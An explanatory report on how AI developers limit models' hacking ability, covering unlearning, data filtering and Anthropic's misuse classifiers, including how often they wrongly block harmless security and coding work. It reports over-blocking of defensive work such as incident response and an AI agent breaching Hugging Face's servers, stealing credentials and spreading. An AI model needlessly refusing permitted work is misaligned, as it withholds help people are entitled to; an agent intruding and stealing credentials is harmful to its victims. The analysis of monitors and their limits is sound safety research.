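Besides reducing Opus 4.7's attack skill in training, Anthropic released the model with automatic safeguards that block high-risk security requests, and invited security professionals to apply for looser ones. The safeguards would have been of little use if training had removed the skill.

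### Unlearning and the WMDP quiz

Researchers have mostly studied unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Ren and colleagues also used WMDP to compare hazardous knowledge with general ability.

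RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes inside itself as it reads. For a text *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the activations at one layer of the model being edited, and *h*₀(*x*) the activations at the same layer of the original. RMU adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$L = \underset{x \in \text{forget}}{\mathbb{E}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \underset{x \in \text{retain}}{\mathbb{E}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

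The 𝔼 signs mark averages over each set of texts. In the first term, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a large number, so the activations on hazardous text move towards something meaningless that later layers can't use. The second term penalises any change on ordinary text, and *α* sets the weight of that penalty. An explanation of memory layout is a problem in either set, because putting it in the forget set damages the model's understanding of ordinary programs, and putting it in the retain set protects knowledge that an exploit needs.

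On the quiz, RMU worked about as well for security as for biology. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions and from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and in both subjects RMU removed a little over four fifths of the model's score above that level. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

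That average masks a sharp drop in accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions, which are close to the target. Accuracy on college computer science held up much better. The security questions cover introductory material that any student or administrator might need. RMU could therefore separate security from the rest of computing fairly well, but it could not remove knowledge of attacks without also removing knowledge used for defense.

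These are old results from small models, but RMU is still used as a baseline, and *DETER* compared its own method with it in November 2026. The more serious limitation is that a quiz can only test what a model recalls. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that knowledge does not guarantee skill, but for removal it matters more that a model can have skill without the knowledge. A model that has forgotten the standard name for the photograph program's mistake could still run the program in a debugger, see 80 bytes going into a space for 64, and work out what they overwrote. We therefore can't infer from a low WMDP score how the same model would do on ExploitBench.

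### Does filtering carry over from biology?

Data filtering has its best record in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce models that had never learned about biological threats. They ran the pretraining documents through a series of rule-based and machine-learning filters and trained on what was left. The models knew far less about the filtered topics but kept their general knowledge. Rathi and Radford describe careful filtering of this kind as highly effective at limiting models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

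K3.1 Pro seems to show a much weaker effect in security, but Moonshot AI ran a different experiment. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining, while Moonshot AI began after pretraining. According to *DETER*, Rathi and Radford found that suppression weakens when filtering starts late. The biology results also come largely from quizzes, whereas Moonshot AI's test requires a working exploit, so K3.1 Pro might have shown a bigger drop on a security quiz.

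Filtering will probably still do less in security than in biology. Knowledge of dangerous organisms is a small specialty, and a model can do most biology without it. Attack skill draws on the same knowledge as systems programming, which no developer of a coding model would give up. A hacking task also supplies much of what a filtered model is missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt. In an exploit task, the prompt normally includes the target's source code, and the model can run the program to test its guesses within seconds. A model has no similarly quick way to fill gaps in its knowledge of biology.

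Rathi and Radford also mention findings that filtering a model's training data to include less of some unwanted content can make it harder to teach the model to refuse requests about that content properly. If this holds for security, a filtered model would recognise fewer attack requests but keep enough programming skill to help with some of them.

Filtering security material from the start of pretraining might remove more than Moonshot AI did, but someone would have to decide what counts as security material. A filter strict enough to discard the bug-triggering tests in V8's patches would also remove some of the best examples of how to check that a fix works.

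## How a misuse classifier sorts security requests

Filtering removed only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. Fable keeps all of Mythos's hacking skill, so Anthropic has to find other ways to limit how people use that skill. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past traffic for patterns of misuse. It also uses a misuse classifier, the safeguard users notice most, which can stop a conversation midway.

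### From the first check to the block

Suppose the developer of the photograph program pastes the faulty code into Fable 5.1 and asks why it crashes and whether the crash could be dangerous. As the model reads the message, it computes activations, the same internal numbers that the unlearning method RMU alters. A small program called a probe turns them into a score. In a linear probe, the simplest kind and one that Anthropic uses in its monitoring, the score is

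$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* so that conversations about security tend to score higher than others. The model already computes *h* to answer, so a probe adds little computation, and Anthropic can run one on all of Fable's traffic.

The probe escalates every conversation it flags as related to cybersecurity, which probably includes a question about a dangerous crash. A second model trained for this task then assesses the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. If the developer had asked about the colour of a button, the probe would probably not have escalated the conversation.

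This order limits what the second model can achieve, because it can't catch an attack that the probe has let through. Suppose the probe escalates 99% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage blocks 98% of the harmful conversations it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The whole system then has

$$\text{recall} = 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 97\%, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$$

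These numbers are invented, but they show why a crude probe can work. The second stage can clear most of the probe's false alarms, but it can't recover anything the probe missed.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testing systems generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes similar training data for the first version of Fable in June.

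The classifiers check the model's output as well as the user's requests, so the usual switch to Opus 4.8 can also happen partway through an answer. At the June launch, users saw a notice that the safety measures had flagged their message for "cybersecurity or biology topics", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). If the classifiers block the request from the developer with the crash, the developer will probably still get a diagnosis, but from a weaker model.

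### What a conversation leaves out

A classifier can learn a lot about the work itself from the user's questions, any code they paste in and, if the model is acting as an agent, the commands it ran and their results. The order of requests can also indicate what the user is trying to do. A user who asks what caused a crash and then asks for a length check is probably repairing the program, but one who goes on to ask which bytes to write is probably not.

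The classifier has no reliable evidence of who owns the program, whether the owner has given permission, or what the user plans to do with the answer. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page, says anyone may use its public models to find vulnerabilities "in your own source code". But code carries no proof of ownership, since a copyright notice at the top of a file is the same whether the user wrote the file or downloaded it.

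A classifier can see a user's intent only if the user reveals it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the scheme that gives approved security professionals looser safeguards, prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent" at every level of access. That rule catches someone who announces a plan to extort a hospital, but not a criminal who sends the same technical request without mentioning the plan. The program relies on evidence from outside the conversation to establish permission. For example, a company's in-house attack team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

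### The four categories

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; hiding from antivirus software; sending stolen data to an outside machine | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; moving through a network | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
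| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services on public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known vulnerabilities; analysing logs; managing updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders. It admits that this is a matter of degree, since defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited techniques, including hiding from security software and moving data out of a network. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

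In most cases, the category depends on the action and its target. Debugging is benign, but debugging malware (software written to do harm) is prohibited use. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is still benign. Testing the security of an industrial control system is high-risk dual use. The categories only occasionally include purpose, as when the prohibited list includes encryption for extortion. Encrypting a folder is an ordinary programming task, and a backup program and ransomware might use the same code to do it.

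The categories also don't rank activities by how criminal they are. The cyber classifiers don't cover theft from cryptocurrency wallets, scams that involve no malware, or cheating at video games. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

### Five requests

The table below sorts five requests that a programmer or administrator might make. The placements are based on a reading of Anthropic's list and were not tested on Fable.

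| Request | Category | Matching entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject captions longer than 64 bytes and add a test for the crash." | Benign | Fixing an identified vulnerability |
| "List every service that our company's public addresses expose." | Low-risk dual use | Enumerating public services |
| "Write a script that tries the factory-set password on every machine in the office." | Benign or high-risk dual use | Network administration; credential attacks |
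| "Make a photograph that takes control of the old version of the viewer." | High-risk dual use | Exploit development |
| "Change our installer so that antivirus software stops flagging it." | Prohibited | Defense evasion |

The password script fits two categories equally well, because it is routine maintenance if the owner has approved it and a credential attack otherwise. The rest of the session might help the classifier choose. If the user has spent an hour on an inventory of office computers, maintenance becomes more likely, although an intruder would want the same inventory. Anthropic's list has no rule for a request that fits two categories, so the label depends on how cautious the classifier is.

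The last request can also be innocent. Antivirus programs sometimes flag harmless software by mistake, and a small company whose customers can't install its product would want that fixed. A malware author also wants their software not to be flagged. The published policy is clearer here than for the password script because it prohibits defense evasion whatever the reason.

The July list doesn't always predict which requests the classifiers interrupt. It classes malware analysis as benign, but by October Anthropic was warning on its help page about real-time safeguards that the classifiers might interrupt this work, and the *Cyber Verification Program* page listed it among the things approved defenders can do. Anthropic may have changed the policy, or the classifiers may have been blocking more than Anthropic intended.

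### The safety margin

Fable blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company deliberately blocks these requests, though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

A misuse classifier usually gives each conversation a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose the scores of harmless security conversations form a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful ones form a bell curve centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any threshold will block some harmless conversations and let some harmful ones through.

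| Threshold | Recall (harmful conversations blocked) | False positive rate (harmless conversations blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 catches another 14% of the harmful conversations and blocks another 14% of the harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches less than 2% more of the harmful conversations but blocks another 15% of the harmless ones. The real curves are unknown and surely less tidy, but the pattern is common. The last few harmful conversations look the most like ordinary work, so catching them means blocking a lot of it.

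Where to put the threshold depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. If a conversation has probability *p* of being harmful, a missed attack costs *M* and a wrongful block costs *B*, blocking is the better choice when

$$pM > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the conversations just above that threshold would be innocent. Fallback helps justify a low threshold, because an answer from Opus 4.8 is better for the user than a refusal.

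By the same reasoning, the right threshold differs between models, because a missed attack does more harm when the model is better at attacking. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It said it knew users would find the extra blocks frustrating, but considered this an acceptable tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. Opus 5 got a narrower margin. Fable 5.1, which followed in September, got a wider one than Opus 5 because, Anthropic said, it had greater cyber capabilities. A harmless request can therefore be blocked on Fable 5.1 but go through on Opus 5, even though the two models have nearly the same written policy.

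Developers can also reduce false positives without letting more attacks through by improving the classifier itself, which in the example would move the two curves further apart. If the harmful scores centred on 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 2.0 would give 98% recall with only 2% false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes updates that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests, though it still has a margin.

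Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report. It blocks the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Neither method helps with the password script. If an administrator and an intruder send the same words in otherwise identical sessions, both conversations get the same score, and any threshold will block both or allow both. Some of the overlap between the curves comes from the classifier's mistakes, which better training can reduce, and the rest comes from missing information about the user.

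Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved essentially full recall on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, which covers the prohibited and high-risk categories. This is reassuring about attacks that resemble those examples, but recall alone is a poor measure of how well a classifier sorts requests, because a system that blocked every conversation would also have perfect recall.

### Source code and compiled programs

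Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to place in the four categories, because defenders and attackers both start with it. The Hacker News (2026) describes the launch classifier as covering offensive work broadly, including reconnaissance, discovery and exploit development. Under the July list, how a search for flaws was treated depended partly on whether other widely available models could have found the same flaws.

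Anthropic introduced a simpler rule with Opus 5 later that month. According to Anthropic, the model's safeguards follow the same policy as Fable 5's, except that every user may look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which contain only machine instructions. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5's safeguards also continued to block penetration testing and exploit generation.

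Anthropic's reason is that searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique. Companies that sell software usually keep the source code private and give customers only the compiled version. The maker of the photograph program can search the source, while a stranger who wants to attack its users may have only the compiled copy. A classifier can't check who owns a program, but it can easily tell source code from compiled code, so the rule uses access to the source as a sign of ownership.

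The sign is unreliable for open-source software, whose source anyone can download. An attacker can ask Opus 5 to search FFmpeg, Firefox or the Linux kernel for flaws as easily as their maintainers can. Anthropic accepts some of this risk, arguing that defenders gain more from finding and reporting flaws than attackers do. That argument is strongest for software with active maintainers, who can fix a flaw soon after someone reports it, and weaker for widely used old programs that nobody maintains.

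The rule also blocks legitimate work on compiled programs. A hospital that bought the photograph viewer might want to check it before installing it on a network with patient records, but the hospital has no source code. A factory may depend on control software from a company that no longer exists. Independent researchers who look for flaws in commercial products, often for a reward from the maker, usually have to work from the compiled version too. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, but it still blocks their requests.

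For source code, the boundary between allowed and blocked requests is now close to where an attack stops resembling everyday programming. A user can have the model find and fix the flaw in the photograph program, but can't have it build the photograph that takes control. Exploit validation falls between the two. A maintainer may have to try exploiting a crash to learn whether it is dangerous, and the help page on real-time safeguards warns that the classifiers may interrupt this work.

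### Did Fable 5 react to the topic?

Security professionals began testing Fable 5 as soon as it came out, and several concluded that it was blocking the whole subject. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) suggested that, if wider testing confirmed Lee's experience, the classifiers might be detecting security as a subject rather than separating harmless from malicious uses.

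Matt Suiche, a security specialist at an AI startup, said in AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable’s guardrails* that a request for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback, and that the filter seemed to depend largely on keywords. Suiche also thought the strictness was understandable at such an early stage.

Anthropic's descriptions differ on whether the classifiers sort requests by topic. In a draft announcement sent to CyberScoop before the launch, the company said the safeguards would "route queries on a narrow set of topics" to Opus 4.8, and the notice shown to users also referred to topics. In its July list, however, it says it doesn't intend to block all cybersecurity work and trains the classifiers to distinguish the four categories. Secure coding, incident response and news about cyberattacks are in the benign category. If the list describes what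 Anthropic wanted in June, the blocks that Lee and Suiche reported were false positives.

Suiche was probably wrong about keywords, since the system relies on a probe of the model's activations and a second language model. But a classifier with a very low threshold can behave much like a keyword filter. A request for secure code mentions attacks, flaws and untrusted input, which may be enough to raise its score above the threshold. The first stage also deliberately selects conversations by topic. If the second stage then clears only those that look very safe, a security professional will find most of the subject blocked.

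The complaints aren't enough to tell a topic filter from a cautious classifier. They came from the first days after launch, and people are more likely to post about a blocked request than about one that went through. A better test would keep the vocabulary the same and change the action, for example by asking Fable to summarise a report on an exploit and then to write the exploit. A topic filter would block both requests every time, while a cautious classifier would block the request to write the exploit but sometimes allow the summary.

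The newer rule is stronger evidence. Searching source code and searching a compiled program are the same topic, so a filter based only on topic would treat them alike. The classifiers on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 treat them differently, so by July Anthropic's system was responding at least partly to the action and its object. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does, so its classifier still responds partly to topic.

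The classifiers for both models mostly cannot tell why someone is making a request, so Anthropic checks people separately. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which opens more of its models' capabilities to legitimate security work, according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). OpenAI would have little need for this program if its ordinary safeguards could recognise a legitimate tester from the conversation alone.

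## How often classifiers block harmless coding

Very few people who use a public AI model are attackers, so even an accurate misuse classifier will mostly block harmless work. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it makes 99 correct blocks and about 9,999 wrong ones. If *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

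$$\frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F} = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

Better recall would barely change this, because a classifier that caught every attack would make 100 correct blocks and still 9,999 wrong ones. For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless session in 10,000.

A service might still accept these numbers, since 99% of harmless sessions go through. But if a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the 9,999 wrongful blocks do slightly more harm than the 99 correct ones prevent.

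### Long sessions

Small error rates add up when a model works as an agent. If a classifier checks every step and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one, the chance of at least one false block in 200 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless coding steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. To keep that chance below 1% over 200 steps, the classifier could make only about one error in 20,000 steps.

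This assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely because all the steps in a session usually concern the same program. Someone repairing the photograph program's memory error will discuss overflows throughout the session, while someone restyling its buttons will never mention them. A classifier could instead make no errors in 199 sessions out of 200 and have a 20% chance of wrongly blocking each step in the remaining one. It would still wrongly block 0.1% of all steps, but only 0.5% of sessions would have any false blocks, and each of those would have about 40.

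An average of 0.2 false blocks per session could mean that many developers are occasionally inconvenienced or that a few are blocked so often they can hardly work.

### Why the overlap with hacking raises the error rate

The errors probably cluster, because some harmless work looks much more like an attack than other harmless work. Suppose again that scores follow bell curves, and that those of harmful sessions centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. To catch 99% of harmful sessions, the developer has to set the threshold at about 2.67. The table shows how that threshold affects three kinds of harmless session, whose scores have the same standard deviation but different averages. All the numbers are invented.

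| Harmless session | Average score | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with computers | 0 | 0.4% |
| Ordinary programming | 1 | 4.7% |
| Debugging a memory error | 2 | 25% |

If these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of harmless sessions, the overall false positive rate is 1%, the same as in the first example. But the developer debugging a memory error has a one in four chance of being blocked. Raising the threshold to 4.67 would lower that chance to 0.4%, but recall would fall from 99% to 63%.

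The more closely a kind of harmless coding resembles hacking, the more of it a classifier has to block to catch a given share of hacking. The average block rate for harmless coding across all users can be low even when the rate is high for people who write compilers, operating systems or security patches.

### What Anthropic has published

Most of Anthropic's figures count interventions, which include both correct and incorrect blocks.

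| Model | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | All sessions and all blocked topics |
| Fable 5 (July) | More false alarms in routine coding; no rate | The classifier announced on 30 June |
| Opus 5 (July) | About 85% fewer interventions than Fable 5 | Cyber classifiers; an expectation based on testing |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | About 60% fewer interventions than Fable 5 | Cyber safeguards; average per Claude Code session |

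The Hacker News points out that the 5% figure for the launch includes correct blocks, but this probably makes little difference to the estimate. Even if one session in 100 was harmful and the classifiers caught every one, they would still have blocked about 4% of harmless sessions.

A bigger problem is that the figure isn't specific to coding. Anthropic counted fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation together, as a share of all sessions, including those with no code. At the time, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so these may have made up much of the total. The rate for coding sessions could be well above or well below 5%.

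Another Fable 5 safeguard, which Anthropic designed to limit help with AI development, shows that a low average can hide a large effect on a few organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable as much as the average organisation, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested.

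The 85% figure for Opus 5 is a forecast, and part of the drop comes from Anthropic's decision to let every Opus 5 user search source code for vulnerabilities. Allowing these searches reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing harmless work from attacks.

The 60% drop in blocks for Fable 5.1 comes from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compares the new safeguards with Fable 5's previous ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says more cautiously that some users could see the benefit. The drop is in the average number of blocks per session, so just as many developers could still meet at least one.

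If both reductions are measured from the same Fable 5 baseline, then for every 100 times classifiers intervene on Fable 5, they would intervene 15 times on Opus 5 and 40 times on Fable 5.1. That would be about 2.7 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5. The baselines may differ because Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier at the end of June, but Anthropic confirms that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

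For the newest version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says only that the system sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. It also includes one indirect sign of how much the safeguards interfere with other technical work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a command line, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The classifiers evidently had little effect on Fable's score there, but scientific computing may look less like hacking than debugging a browser does.

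### The closest figure to a false positive rate

A test for the Fable 5.1 system card came closest to measuring the share of harmless coding sessions that classifiers block. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities and responding to a break-in. It then measured how much of this work different models' classifiers would block. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the most, Fable 5.1's significantly less, and those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 less still.

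This comparison is more useful than a count of interventions, because every block in it should be a mistake. But the word "purely" excludes many of the hardest cases. A maintainer who writes a crashing input to confirm a bug, then fixes the bug, has done work that looks partly offensive. If the grader left out such sessions, the test understated how often the classifiers interrupt real security maintenance. The sample also came from users of older models, who may have used them for different work or already learned to avoid requests that trigger a block.

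A second test in the system card measured how often classifiers blocked searches for vulnerabilities, separating permitted searches of source code from forbidden searches of compiled programs. On source code, Fable 5.1 blocked less than Fable 5 and about as much as Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did not block every forbidden search, so some of its leniency towards defensive coding may come from a looser classifier rather than a more accurate one.

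Anthropic's definition of a false positive also varies. The Fable 5.1 system card describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", while Anthropic's description of the safeguards framework defines them as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". A harmless request that falls inside the safety margin, or one for an authorised penetration test, is a false positive under the second definition but arguably not under the first, because Anthropic meant to block it. Anthropic could therefore eliminate unintended blocks and still stop a lot of legitimate work.

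### Refusals by the model itself

A model can also refuse a harmless request without a classifier blocking it. Researchers began measuring such refusals in security before separate classifiers became the main obstacle. In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 proposed a "false refusal rate" and a set of security requests that sound risky but are harmless. It found that many models at the time could answer most of these requests while still refusing most unsafe ones.

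Current Claude models rarely refuse harmless questions on their own. Anthropic tested them with the production classifiers switched off, using harmless questions about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt. The figures for Fable 5 were 0.01% and 0.59%. These were single questions on many subjects, so the results don't measure refusals in long coding sessions. They do suggest that the classifier usually causes the blocks programmers encounter with Fable, and that a test without the classifier would miss almost all of them.

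OpenAI also used both methods for GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses harmless ones less often. This comparison covers the two models' answers across many subjects and doesn't measure how often the monitoring interrupts harmless programming.

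### What outside tests found

In the month Fable 5 came out, an anonymous tester used Claude Code to ask it 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifiers blocked 43 of them, all about biology, chemistry or medicine. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology, one of which asked about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

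Fable 5 also answered all 15 questions on computer security. With so few questions, the true block rate could be as high as about one in five, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working on code. But the result is some evidence against the idea that any mention of security triggered a block. It is also consistent with the suspicion that biology made up much of the 5% at launch.

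In the same month, the software security company Endor Labs ran a larger and more relevant test, with 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model engaged with all 200 and made no safety refusals. The true refusal rate for such tasks is therefore probably below 2%, which is hard to reconcile with Matt Suiche's complaint that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback.

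The count may leave out requests that fell back to Opus 4.8, since those were answered rather than refused. However, Endor Labs ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, where the anonymous tester saw blocks appear as error messages, so they would have been hard to miss. Endor Labs was mainly testing whether Fable 5 writes safe code, which it did not do especially well.

Both tests predate the classifier that Anthropic announced on 30 June. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, measured Fable 5 before and after that change. The model's score on Mercor's coding test, APEX-SWE, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, while its results on office tasks, such as those in professional services, hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent more requests to Opus 4.8, a model that scores 45.3% by itself.

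These scores allow a rough estimate of how many tasks the classifier interrupted. Suppose Opus 4.8 took over a share *b* of the tasks from the start, and these were no harder or easier than the rest. Then

$$b = \frac{64.8 - 54.8}{64.8 - 45.3} \approx 0.51$$

so Opus 4.8 would have handled about half of them. At the other extreme, if every interruption made the task fail, interrupting about 15% of tasks would be enough to explain the drop. Some of the 10 points may be luck, since two runs of the same test rarely give identical scores. Even so, the estimate suggests that the new classifier interrupted a much larger share of these coding tasks than the 5% average for all sessions at launch.

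The two figures can both be right. A benchmark task may take an agent many steps, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. APEX-SWE also consists entirely of software work, while the launch average includes requests unrelated to software. Mercor's result applies to Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards.

### Who decides what is harmless?

Measuring a false positive rate requires labelling sessions as harmful or harmless, which is harder than it looks. Labellers can agree closely and still produce inaccurate labels if they are judging something other than harmfulness.

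Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, combined eight collections of malicious requests into a bank of 6,675 prompts. Five language models labelled each prompt as a request for either working code or knowledge, and the majority label was used. On the 3,133 prompts that an earlier panel of five different models had also labelled, the two panels gave the same label 94.45% of the time. Because all the prompts came from malicious collections, neither panel was tested on telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

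One collection in the bank shows why that decision would be difficult. Its 1,995 prompts present malicious requests as part of a penetration test, a compliance audit or security research. Each comes with a note explaining the harmful intent behind it, but a classifier on a public service would receive only the prompt.

Another collection has 1,377 ordinary-looking developer requests that state no malicious purpose. They count as malicious because they can lead a model to put links to scam websites in its code. A developer could send one innocently, in which case the request would be harmless even though the answer was not. Together these two collections make up just over half the bank.

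Rare attacks create a further problem, because two labellers can agree almost all the time without telling anything apart. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is how often the labellers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On one of Young and Moody's collections, pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was −0.006, because nearly every label was "code" and chance alone would have produced as much agreement. Labels for real traffic could have the same weakness. In the example of a million sessions, a grader that called everything harmless would be right 99.99% of the time and would miss all 100 attacks.

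A grader's mistakes also distort the measured false positive rate. Suppose 5% of the sampled sessions are harmful, the grader labels a tenth of these harmless, and the classifier correctly blocks every harmful session. A true false positive rate of 1% would then be measured as 1.5%. The opposite error, an underestimate, may be more likely when one company writes the policy for both systems. If the grader and the classifier both wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, those blocks aren't counted as false positives.

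It is uncertain how well language models match human judgement on such questions. In earlier research that Young and Moody cite, GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety had a correlation of only 0.59 with people's. Newer models may do better, but even human graders would often have to guess at intent.

Young and Moody encountered over-blocking in their own study. One of their five judges never labelled 123 of the prompts because the service hosting it rejected them under its content policy, even though the researchers were asking only for a harmless one-word classification. On one collection, the service rejected 115 of 520 requests, or 22%. It apparently reacted to the malicious text inside each request rather than to the task.

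Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to measure its own errors. By default it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find and reduce false positives. It could run Fable's classifiers on sessions from users whose work it has already checked, without acting on the results, and count how many it would have blocked. Since nearly all of that work should be authorised, the count would depend much less on a grader's guess about intent. But it would not give a false positive rate for the much larger group of developers who never apply for verification because they don't think of their work as security.

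## What over-blocking costs, and what verified access restores

A block rate counts all wrongful blocks equally, but some do far more harm than others. A developer restyling a website can rephrase the request and carry on. A security team responding to a break-in may not have time to do that. Its questions will also be full of the attacker's commands, the sort of text that triggers a misuse classifier.

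### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, ran code on a machine that processed it, stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The log of the agent's actions had more than 17,000 entries, so the security team wanted language models to read it.

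Hugging Face's team first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident response. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, running on the company's own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days.

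The disclosure did not name the models that failed. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reports that the official analysis identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards treated studying an exploit much like using one. If so, the blocks were false positives under Anthropic's own four-category list, which classes incident response as benign use. The mistakes were understandable, though, because someone who wanted to repeat the attack could submit the same log and ask how it worked.

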